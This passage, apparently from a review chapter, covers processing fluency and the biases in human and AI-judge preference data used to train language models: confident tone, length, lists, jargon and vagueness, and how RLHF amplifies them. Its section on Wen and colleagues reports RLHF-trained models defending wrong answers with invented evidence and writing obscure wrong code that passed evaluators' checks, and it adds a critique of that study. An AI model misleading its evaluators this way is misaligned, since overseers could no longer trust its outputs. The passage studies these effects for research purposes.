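Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr proposed a different solution in 2015, the pleasure-interest model, which separates two reasons for liking something. People first react automatically, with pleasure if something is easy to process and displeasure if it is difficult. If they are motivated to keep thinking, they may become interested if they make progress with something that was difficult at first. They become confused if they make no progress, and bored if there was nothing to work out. People can therefore end up liking a poem that seemed obscure on first reading more than a greeting-card verse.

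On this model, the balance between pleasure and interest depends on how much effort people are willing to put in. An annotator with hundreds of answers to rate may stop at a first reaction. But more thought does not always help people judge what they like. Reber and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which some participants had to explain why they liked certain posters before choosing one to take home. These participants later enjoyed their posters less than those who had chosen without giving reasons. The study concerned personal taste, and there is no reason to think that explaining a judgement makes it less accurate when the answer can be checked.

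### When difficulty counts in something's favour

How easily people process an object, and how much they like it, can depend on the task they are doing. Winkielman and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment with androgynous faces, which combine male and female features. When participants only had to detect whether a face was present, they processed these faces easily and liked them. When they had to classify each face as male or female, they found the same faces difficult to process and disliked them.

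Knowing the people pictured can have a similar effect. People usually like a computer-made blend of several strangers' faces more than the faces themselves, because the blend is closer to a typical face. But when they know the individuals well, they prefer the original faces, because the blend doesn't match anyone they expect to see.

People can also take difficulty as a good sign, depending on what they think it means. In a 2001 experiment by Winkielman and Schwarz, participants recalled either four neutral events from childhood, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard. The experimenters told some participants that people have trouble remembering childhood when something bad happened in it. Among these participants, those who had recalled twelve events judged their childhoods less favourably than those who had recalled four. The experimenters told others that such trouble means nothing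 bad happened, and in this group those who had recalled twelve events judged their childhoods more favourably than those who had recalled four.

This experiment separates the feeling of ease from how people interpret it. The participants with the harder task presumably found it equally unpleasant whatever the experimenters had told them, but their beliefs about memory determined what they concluded from it. Consumers seem to already have beliefs about what ease or difficulty means. In a study by Hyejeung Cho and Schwarz, people judged an electronic gadget more innovative after reading its description in a hard-to-read font. In other research, products advertised in an easy-to-read font sometimes seemed less valuable, presumably because they seemed more ordinary.

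People also differ in how they value effort. In a recent experiment that Winkielman and colleagues describe, participants chose between money and a mug that they could get only by climbing stairs. More stairs made the mug more attractive to some participants and less attractive to others. For some, a little effort raised its value and a lot lowered it. Readers might disagree in a similar way about whether a difficult text is profound or badly written, although the experiment tested physical effort, not reading.

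How much people value ease of processing also depends on their goals. A traveller looking for the right platform wants a clear answer, but someone watching a mystery may not want to know the ending yet. In a 2011 experiment, participants whom researchers had put in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones. A good mood can have the same effect, so feelings unrelated to what people are judging can change how much they value ease. People may also dislike a clear political message because they can easily see that it contradicts their views.

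Winkielman and colleagues combine expectations, beliefs about effort and goals in a single model. It describes human judgement more realistically than the original theory, but it makes it harder to predict how ease will affect a rating, because a researcher first needs to know what the rater expected, what they think difficulty means and whether they wanted a quick answer. The original prediction that people prefer what is easy remains a sensible default when a rater wants to understand something and has no reason to value difficulty.

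### Feelings about what a picture shows

When people judge a picture's beauty, they react to what it shows as well as to how easy it is to process, and these reactions can conflict. Reber and colleagues give the example of a blurred photograph of a rotting carcass. Sharpening the photograph makes it easier to see, which is mildly pleasant, but also makes the carcass more revolting.

In *Bad Beauty*, Duer, Weiler and Jacobsen (2026) compared feelings about a picture's subject with unrelated moods. They asked 501 German speakers, none of them photography experts, to look at 25 photographs of polluted places and answer "Is this a beautiful picture?" for each on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants saw neutral captions with general information about each place, while others saw captions about the damage to the environment.

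Before seeing any photographs, participants spent at least three minutes reading a text meant to influence their mood. To produce a good mood, the researchers used funny passages from children's essays. For a bad mood, they used an account of two executions in the electric chair, and for a neutral mood, a passage about how ideas of the universe have changed. They presented the reading as part of a separate test of text perception so that participants would not connect it with the photographs.

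| Condition | Average beauty rating |
|---|---|
| Neutral captions | 3.73 |
| Captions about environmental damage | 3.21 |
| Good mood | 3.59 |
| Neutral mood | 3.49 |
| Bad mood | 3.33 |

The captions about damage lowered the ratings by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). Mood had a weaker and less certain effect. The overall test across the three moods was not significant (*p* = 0.081), but the good-mood group gave higher ratings than the bad-mood group (*d* = 0.25). The neutral group did not differ reliably from either.

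When the captions were about damage, participants who cared more about protecting nature gave lower ratings. With neutral captions, environmental values made no detectable difference, although the photographs showed the same pollution. The captions about damage probably drew attention to something these participants found upsetting.

The experiment does not show that feelings about the subject are always twice as powerful as unrelated moods. Participants read the mood text once, at the beginning, but a new caption with every photograph. The researchers could not check how long the moods lasted, because they measured mood only after the ratings. They waited because asking earlier might have prompted people to discount their mood. In a pretest with 72 other people, the execution text did not produce a reliably worse mood than the neutral text.

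Besides changing participants' feelings, the captions gave them information about the scene, and some may have thought it wrong to call environmental damage beautiful, however they felt. As with a flattering AI answer, the content and the feeling changed together. The captions should have made no difference if the question was only about the image, but the damage was relevant if the question was about the whole scene.

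## Confident answers and missed factual errors: an experiment with AI outputs

A chatbot's tone may not match its accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident or hesitant tone changes how many factual errors annotators notice, and how much such errors affect an overall quality score. They used models available in mid-2023, which were far weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates they found are no guide to current systems. Annotators' responses to confident wording have probably changed less, and later studies with other models provide a partial check.

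### What an overall score captures

Hosking and colleagues chose three tasks without an answer key: summarising a news article, writing a product description and explaining how to do something. They collected answers from four models and added human-written texts for the same prompts, for a total of 900 texts.

One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
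- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency, meaning that the text misrepresents information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers kept the groups separate because looking for errors might change how people score a text. They also asked the error-checkers for overall scores, and these were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's scores were. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to the checking, but some of the difference would arise anyway, because a person who dislikes a text will tend to find more errors in it and also score it lower.

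The researchers then used lasso regression, which sets weak effects to zero, to estimate how many points the overall score falls when each type of error is present. Six of the ten types lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. The four types with no effect were also the rarest, so the result does not mean that people tolerate harmful answers.

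A large penalty for refusals is reasonable, since a refusal gives the user nothing. The small penalty for factual errors could mean that the scorers cared little about accuracy or that they didn't notice the errors. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. The error-checkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the scorers were not.

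The regression can't separate these explanations, partly because its error labels also came from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Missed errors and false alarms would both make the penalty look smaller than it was.

### How a bad impression spreads

To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these mismatched answers below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were clearly reading the answers.

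The mismatched answers also tested whether annotators could judge one quality separately from another. A correct recipe for plum jam is still correct if the user asked how to mend a tap, and annotators had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They rightly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance and inconsistency but not for repetition or formatting. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers.

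Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly formed a poor opinion of the whole answer, which then influenced their judgement of each type of error. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Some annotators may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "not a correct answer to this question". That would not explain why annotators also reported more self-contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question.

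It is less clear whether this was validation bias. Annotators may have been irritated by a useless answer and taken their irritation as a sign that its facts were wrong. Or they may have reasoned, without irritation, that a model that answers the wrong question is probably unreliable in other ways. The study did not measure feelings, so it can't distinguish between the two.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar pattern. They showed 800 Americans one picture each of a social situation, with an AI model's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning had passed checks for missing steps, contradictions and invented details. In this sound reasoning, 4% of people reported an error when the verdict matched the label in the researchers' source data, compared with 27% when it did not. Many of the 27% seem to have treated their disagreement with the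 verdict as an error in the reasoning, though disagreement is a fair reason to examine an argument more closely.

Separate questions may still be better than one overall evaluation, as Forer concluded, but people who rate accuracy and relevance separately do not necessarily judge them independently.

### Hidden instructions to sound confident or cautious

The first part of the study had no independent check of the facts. In the second part, Hosking and colleagues added one and varied the style of the answers by giving the models one of four instructions, which the annotators could not see. The instructions were to be authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the topic well; to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not; to use short, simple words suitable for a child; or to use long words and technical terms. Including some written without any of these instructions, there were 1,500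 answers.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers with each type of error. It leaves out refusals, which made up 3.5% of the answers given with no added instruction and 24% of the cautious ones.

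| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. The researchers marked about 11 assertive answers as factually wrong for each one that crowdworkers marked. The ratio was about five to one for answers written without a tone instruction and less than two to one for cautious answers.

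The crowdworkers also reported the most factual errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, the opposite of what the researchers found. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

The researchers' labels are the weakest part of this comparison. Hosking and colleagues call themselves "experts" in quotation marks and admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of each answer, so they may have checked assertive answers more closely. The sample also seems small. Their percentages fit 50 to 60 answers in each style, with factual errors found in about 14 assertive answers and six cautious ones. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that assertive answers contained more errors. It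 gives better evidence against the crowdworkers' ratings, which implied that assertive answers contained fewer.

The way the researchers combined labels may also have exaggerated the gap. In the first part, they used the majority view of four annotators, so an error that only one of them noticed did not count. Suppose they did the same in the second part, and each annotator had a 20% chance of noticing an error in an assertive answer and a 40% chance in a cautious one. If a tie counts as half, the combined labels would include about 10% of the errors in assertive answers and 35% of those in cautious answers, so a twofold difference would become more than threefold.

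These percentages also do not show whether crowdworkers and researchers marked the same answers. Cautious wording may have helped crowdworkers find real errors, or it may have made them more willing to call any answer wrong. Heck and Schmidt raised the same question about repetition.

### Assertiveness and perceived quality

Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and quality scores was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, since a confident tone may raise the score or a good answer may seem more confident.

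The wording of the question makes the second possibility more likely than it sounds. Annotators rated "how assertive and persuasive" each answer was, rather than assertiveness alone. People tend to find a good answer persuasive whatever its tone, which would raise the correlation between these ratings and quality.

The researchers set the tone of the answers with hidden instructions, so the results give some evidence about whether tone affects scores. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers with no instruction. But the instructions also changed the content. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model with the cautious instruction produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and an explanation of ordinary gin instead. A low score for that answer is not a bias, because the instruction changed the answer's quality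 (*q* in the rating formula from the first section) as well as its style.

If annotators do reward confidence, training on their scores should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in assertiveness to RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere.

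More recent preference data show a similar pattern. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed about 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in 2024. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of traits such as confidence and factual correctness, and the researchers measured how well each trait matched the voters' choices on a scale from −1 to 1. Confidence scored 0.10, factual correctness 0.11, and admitting uncertainty or limitations −0.05. These correlations are weak, and confident answers may have been better in other ways.

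### Ease, feeling or a sign of expertise

The results give little support to the idea that confident answers seem more accurate because they are easier to process. "The capital is Tarawa" is simpler than "The capital may possibly be Tarawa", but if ease were the main reason, simple language should have helped even more. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, and their estimates did not vary significantly with complexity. This is not a clean test, because annotators also rated simple answers as less assertive, which may have cancelled out any benefit of ease. The researchers also did not measure how easily people read the answers.

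The annotators' feelings are a more plausible explanation. A program that scores how positive a text sounds also scored the assertive answers differently from the cautious ones. In its assertive version, Llama 2 called sloe gin "classic, delicious, and versatile" and said it would be delighted to help. Annotators may have responded to this enthusiasm as well as to the confidence, and may have found the hedging tiresome. If so, the missed errors were partly due to validation bias.

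People may also treat confidence as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. The best evidence comes from Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited English speakers who were also fluent in French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language, and gave them hard geography questions in both languages. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", before choosing whether to rely on it or look the answer up, so the content of the answer could not influence them.

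Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Those who spoke Japanese also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge even when they are fairly sure, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. This fits the idea that people interpret confidence according to social convention. Ease of processing and feelings could still contribute, since bilingual people may read one language more easily or feel differently about it.

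Trusting a confident speaker is sensible if confident speakers are usually right. Whether confident AI answers are usually right depends on the model. When Rathi and colleagues asked models to state their certainty in English, the answers that expressed the most certainty were wrong 11% of the time for GPT-4o and 38% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction produced the confidence, so it was not a sign of knowledge. Annotators who relied on it were biased, but if they only misjudged the model's expertise, this was neither validation bias nor processing bias.

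### Whether hedging helps people find errors

Park and colleagues varied tone more precisely in their study of moral reasoning by changing only the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" or "obvious" in another. They kept the length almost the same and planted errors in most of the reasoning. Each participant read one version and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

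| Tone | Reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

People reported significantly fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, although their trust in the system and agreement with its verdict hardly changed. This supports Hosking and colleagues' main finding, using a newer model and without their changes to content. But the effect was much smaller than theirs, which suggests that the hidden instructions did more than change the tone.

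Park and colleagues describe the result as a failure to notice errors, but part of it may be a reluctance to report them. Across all tones, people reported an error in 39% of reasoning with a missing step, 69% with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail and 15.5% with no planted error. The average for the three flawed types is about 58%, well above any figure in the table, so the table's figures appear to include the sound reasoning too. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

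In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In their main test of wording, 179 people each saw 40 questions with AI answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

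People trusted the answers more with each increase in stated confidence or length. The researchers calculated how often a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so the longer explanations raised trust without helping people recognise correct answers. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure.

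*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar effect on trust from explanations by a newer model, DeepSeek V3, in an experiment with exam problems. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People accepted 57.3% of answers without an explanation and 66.0% of those with an argument in their favour. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, acceptance was again 57.3%, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% without an explanation. With only 25 people in each group, that improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

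*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. An annotator who already holds a view may therefore react differently to a confident answer than one who knows nothing about the subject.

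Hedging is most useful when it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the cases in which the stated confidence happened to fit the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But people also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, even when the AI's wording correctly indicated that it might be wrong.

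## Length, structure, jargon and vagueness in the data that train AI models

When annotators favour confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to give such answers higher scores. The same can happen with other features of style, such as length, bullet points and technical vocabulary. Some of these preferences come from annotators, but others appear or grow during training.

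### How style enters the votes

The formula for preferences in the first section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gave each answer a single number. Splitting that number into quality and style shows what a bias does to the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ*q* + *β*Δ*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

Here Δ*q* is how much better A is than B, Δ*s* is how much more of some stylistic feature A has than B, and *β* is the weight judges give that feature. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

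Suppose B is the better answer, so Δ*q* = −0.5, but only A uses bullet points, so Δ*s* = 1. Judges who ignore style will choose A 38% of the time, because σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. If judges instead give bullet points a weight of 0.8, they will choose A 57% of the time, because σ(−0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.57.

More votes reduce random error but not a bias that judges share (see the first section), so A's share of the votes settles at 57% instead of the 38% it would get without the bias. A reward model that fits these votes will score A 0.3 above B, when it should score A 0.5 below B.

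Opposite tastes largely cancel out. If half the judges gave bullet points a weight of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, A would win about 39% of the votes, almost the same as without the bias.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this reasoning to annotators' feelings. They suggest that people who spend months reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of judgements come from annotators in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The comforting answer then gains 0.12 in reward.

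Shared working conditions can also make annotators' judgements more similar. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it in preference data.

### Answers that differ in one feature

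In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the same stylistic features as people do. They studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so comparing ordinary answers would not isolate the effect of length. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature. In one example, adding jargon turned a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change other things, such as how smoothly the text reads, so GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and set the original aside.

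The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Most judges were paid participants, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge.

The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people preferred it. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. They scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people preferred it.

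Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 12.6% of the structure pairs but on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Two judges who chose independently, one picking jargon 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at recognising where people would accept jargon.

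Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human judgements. The researchers report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so only about one verdict in six was unanimous. If people had chosen at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, about one verdict in seven would have been unanimous. As a group, people leaned towards the shorter answers, but three votes are weak evidence of which answer was better in a particular pair. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, though those judges knew what the study was about.

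### Where the reward models' preferences come from

A reward model may give higher scores to answers with a certain feature because people like that feature, because it happens to accompany better answers in the training data, or because the model gives it more weight than the data justify. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for these causes in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection.

Reward models' preference for structure seems to reflect a real human preference. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. Reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people also chose them about that often when the answers were otherwise alike. In ordinary pairs, other differences between the answers partly hide the preference, so the higher rate in the reward models does not by itself show that they amplified it. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports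 a similar pattern in HH-RLHF, another dataset of human choices, where "clear, distinct sections" had one of the largest positive weights in a statistical model with 50 features.

Jargon looks more like a chance correlation. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time, yet the study's participants usually rejected jargon when the answers differed in no other way. Well-informed answers may simply contain more technical terms, and such pairs don't give a reward model enough information to separate the effect of knowledge from that of vocabulary. Alternatively, the people who chose the preferred answers in the training data may have liked jargon more than the study's participants did.

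Amplification is more plausible for length and vagueness. Each had about the same correlation with the labels in the training data as with people's choices between the altered answers, so the labels do not explain why the reward models favoured longer and vaguer versions. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and the choice of answer was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

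Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. But developers build reward models from existing language models, which may already respond to these features. The 2,500 pairs also may not represent the whole collection.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much data it takes to create a preference for lists. They removed every pair containing a list from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, this model favoured the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. These made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, but they raised the figure to 77.5%.

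The same amount of data raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs probably had so much influence because only the formatting could explain their labels. The preference started at 57.5% even though the researchers had already removed every training pair that contained bold text, so some of it must have come from elsewhere.

### Whether ease explains these preferences

Structure is the most plausible case of processing bias among these features. A list separates the points of an answer and makes them easier to find, which could make the answer seem more accurate or complete than it is. But a list can also improve the answer, especially when someone has asked for instructions.

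Jargon makes a text harder to understand, and extra length makes it slower to read. If people judged only by ease, they would avoid both, and they usually did avoid them in the altered answers. When annotators favour long or technical answers in ordinary data, they probably do so for reasons other than ease. Technical terms can suggest expertise, much as a hard-to-read description made a gadget seem more innovative.

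Longer answers often contain more information. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People can want more information and still dislike padding, so this finding is consistent with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who told GPT-4o to make answers longer without changing anything else.

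Vagueness could make text easier or harder to process, since a general statement may be easy to read, but a reader who wants to act on it has to work out what it means. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. None of these studies measured reading speed or feelings, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### How training amplifies a preference

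When developers train a language model to earn a high reward, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(*r* / *λ*),

where *r* is the answer's reward, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "is proportional to".

In the earlier example, the reward model scored the worse answer, A, 0.3 above B. Suppose the language model originally wrote A and B equally often, and the penalty is 0.1. After training, A is exp(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 20 times as likely as B, so the model writes A about 95% of the time, even though annotators chose it in only 57% of their votes. If the reward had depended only on quality, the model would have written A less than 1% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this result exactly, but it moves the model in the same direction.

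Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens. Their main theorem applies to any trait of an answer, such as containing a list or a technical term. Training makes the trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(*r* / *λ*) among the original model's answers. Under light training, the trait becomes more common if answers with it earn a higher average reward than answers without it. Under heavier training, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Training can do little to change how often a trait appears if the original model almost always or almost never shows it.

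A similar rule applies when a developer leaves the language model unchanged, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 30% of a model's answers use lists, and these always get a higher reward than the rest. If the developer generates eight answers, the one kept will use a list 94% of the time, because all eight lack a list only 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06).

Zhang and colleagues observed amplification when they trained a version of Llama 3 that already used many lists and a lot of bold text. They trained it on pairs of its own answers ranked by a reward model. They did this with four reward models, including the one trained only on the filtered data, and each time the language model ended up using more of this formatting.

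### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. People then had three minutes per story question and ten minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct.

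The story questions used two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
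|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. Afterwards, they defended wrong answers about the stories more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs became harder to read, with more complex logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. Being hard to read therefore seems to have helped these programs win approval, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators simply preferred code that is easy to read.

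The study drew wide interest, but its experimental set-up had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

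When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the missing text and using a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but restored the missing-text problems, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the training with the other two rewards. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

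Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but they illustrate what can happen when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. An annotator who has no time to check an answer creates a milder form of the same problem.

### Newer reward models and AI judges

Developers have known for years about the preference for length, and some have selected their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. Padding does not make a correct answer wrong, so a reward model should pick each correct version over the incorrect answer equally often.

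An older reward model could not distinguish the shorter correct answers from incorrect ones, but it often scored the padded correct answers higher, apparently because they were long. Developers of several newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for this bias, as those models were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised expressions of doubt. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hosking and colleagues found a similar preference for a confident tone among crowdworkers, though the reward models' preference may not come entirely from human choices.

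*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of Chatbot Arena responses in which people's votes conflicted with style. On average, the models agreed with the voters in only 33% of these pairs. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so this figure doesn't measure the models' general accuracy. But guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so style evidently pulled the scores in the wrong direction.

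Developers also use general-purpose chatbots as judges, to compare models and to label training data. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five chatbots pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, four chatbots chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% average of two human annotators. With only two people and 30 pairs, the human figure is imprecise, but it is far below the highest chatbot rate.

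The chatbots differed in their preferences for length. Llama 3.3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five usually recognised when a short answer was incomplete. These models are no longer the most capable, and the differences between them suggest that later models could have different biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length, and found that even strong AI judges and reward models were susceptible to several.

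An AI judge can therefore add its own biases to the data. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared, GPT-4 typically favoured length and formatting more strongly than people did. The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately and the scores were then averaged. Scoring these separately may have reduced the bias, though the datasets differ in other ways.

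### Removing one bias without creating another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then retrained the models to score the original preferred answer above the altered one, with 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature.

The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number in the last column means the reward models agreed with people more often after retraining.

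| Feature | Change in how often reward models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

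Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But agreement clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models had already matched people's liking for lists, so teaching them to avoid lists probably made them less accurate. Developers need to know what people prefer before treating a feature as a fault.

Editing a finished reward model takes fewer resources than retraining it. Fein and colleagues found and removed directions in the models' internal representations corresponding to length and hedging. This reduced both biases without noticeably lowering general accuracy, but it worked poorly for more complex biases such as sycophancy. Liu and colleagues prepared edits for several features and chose which to apply to each new dataset. On their Chatbot Arena test, the edits raised average agreement with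 people from 33% to about 51%, which is only about as good as guessing.

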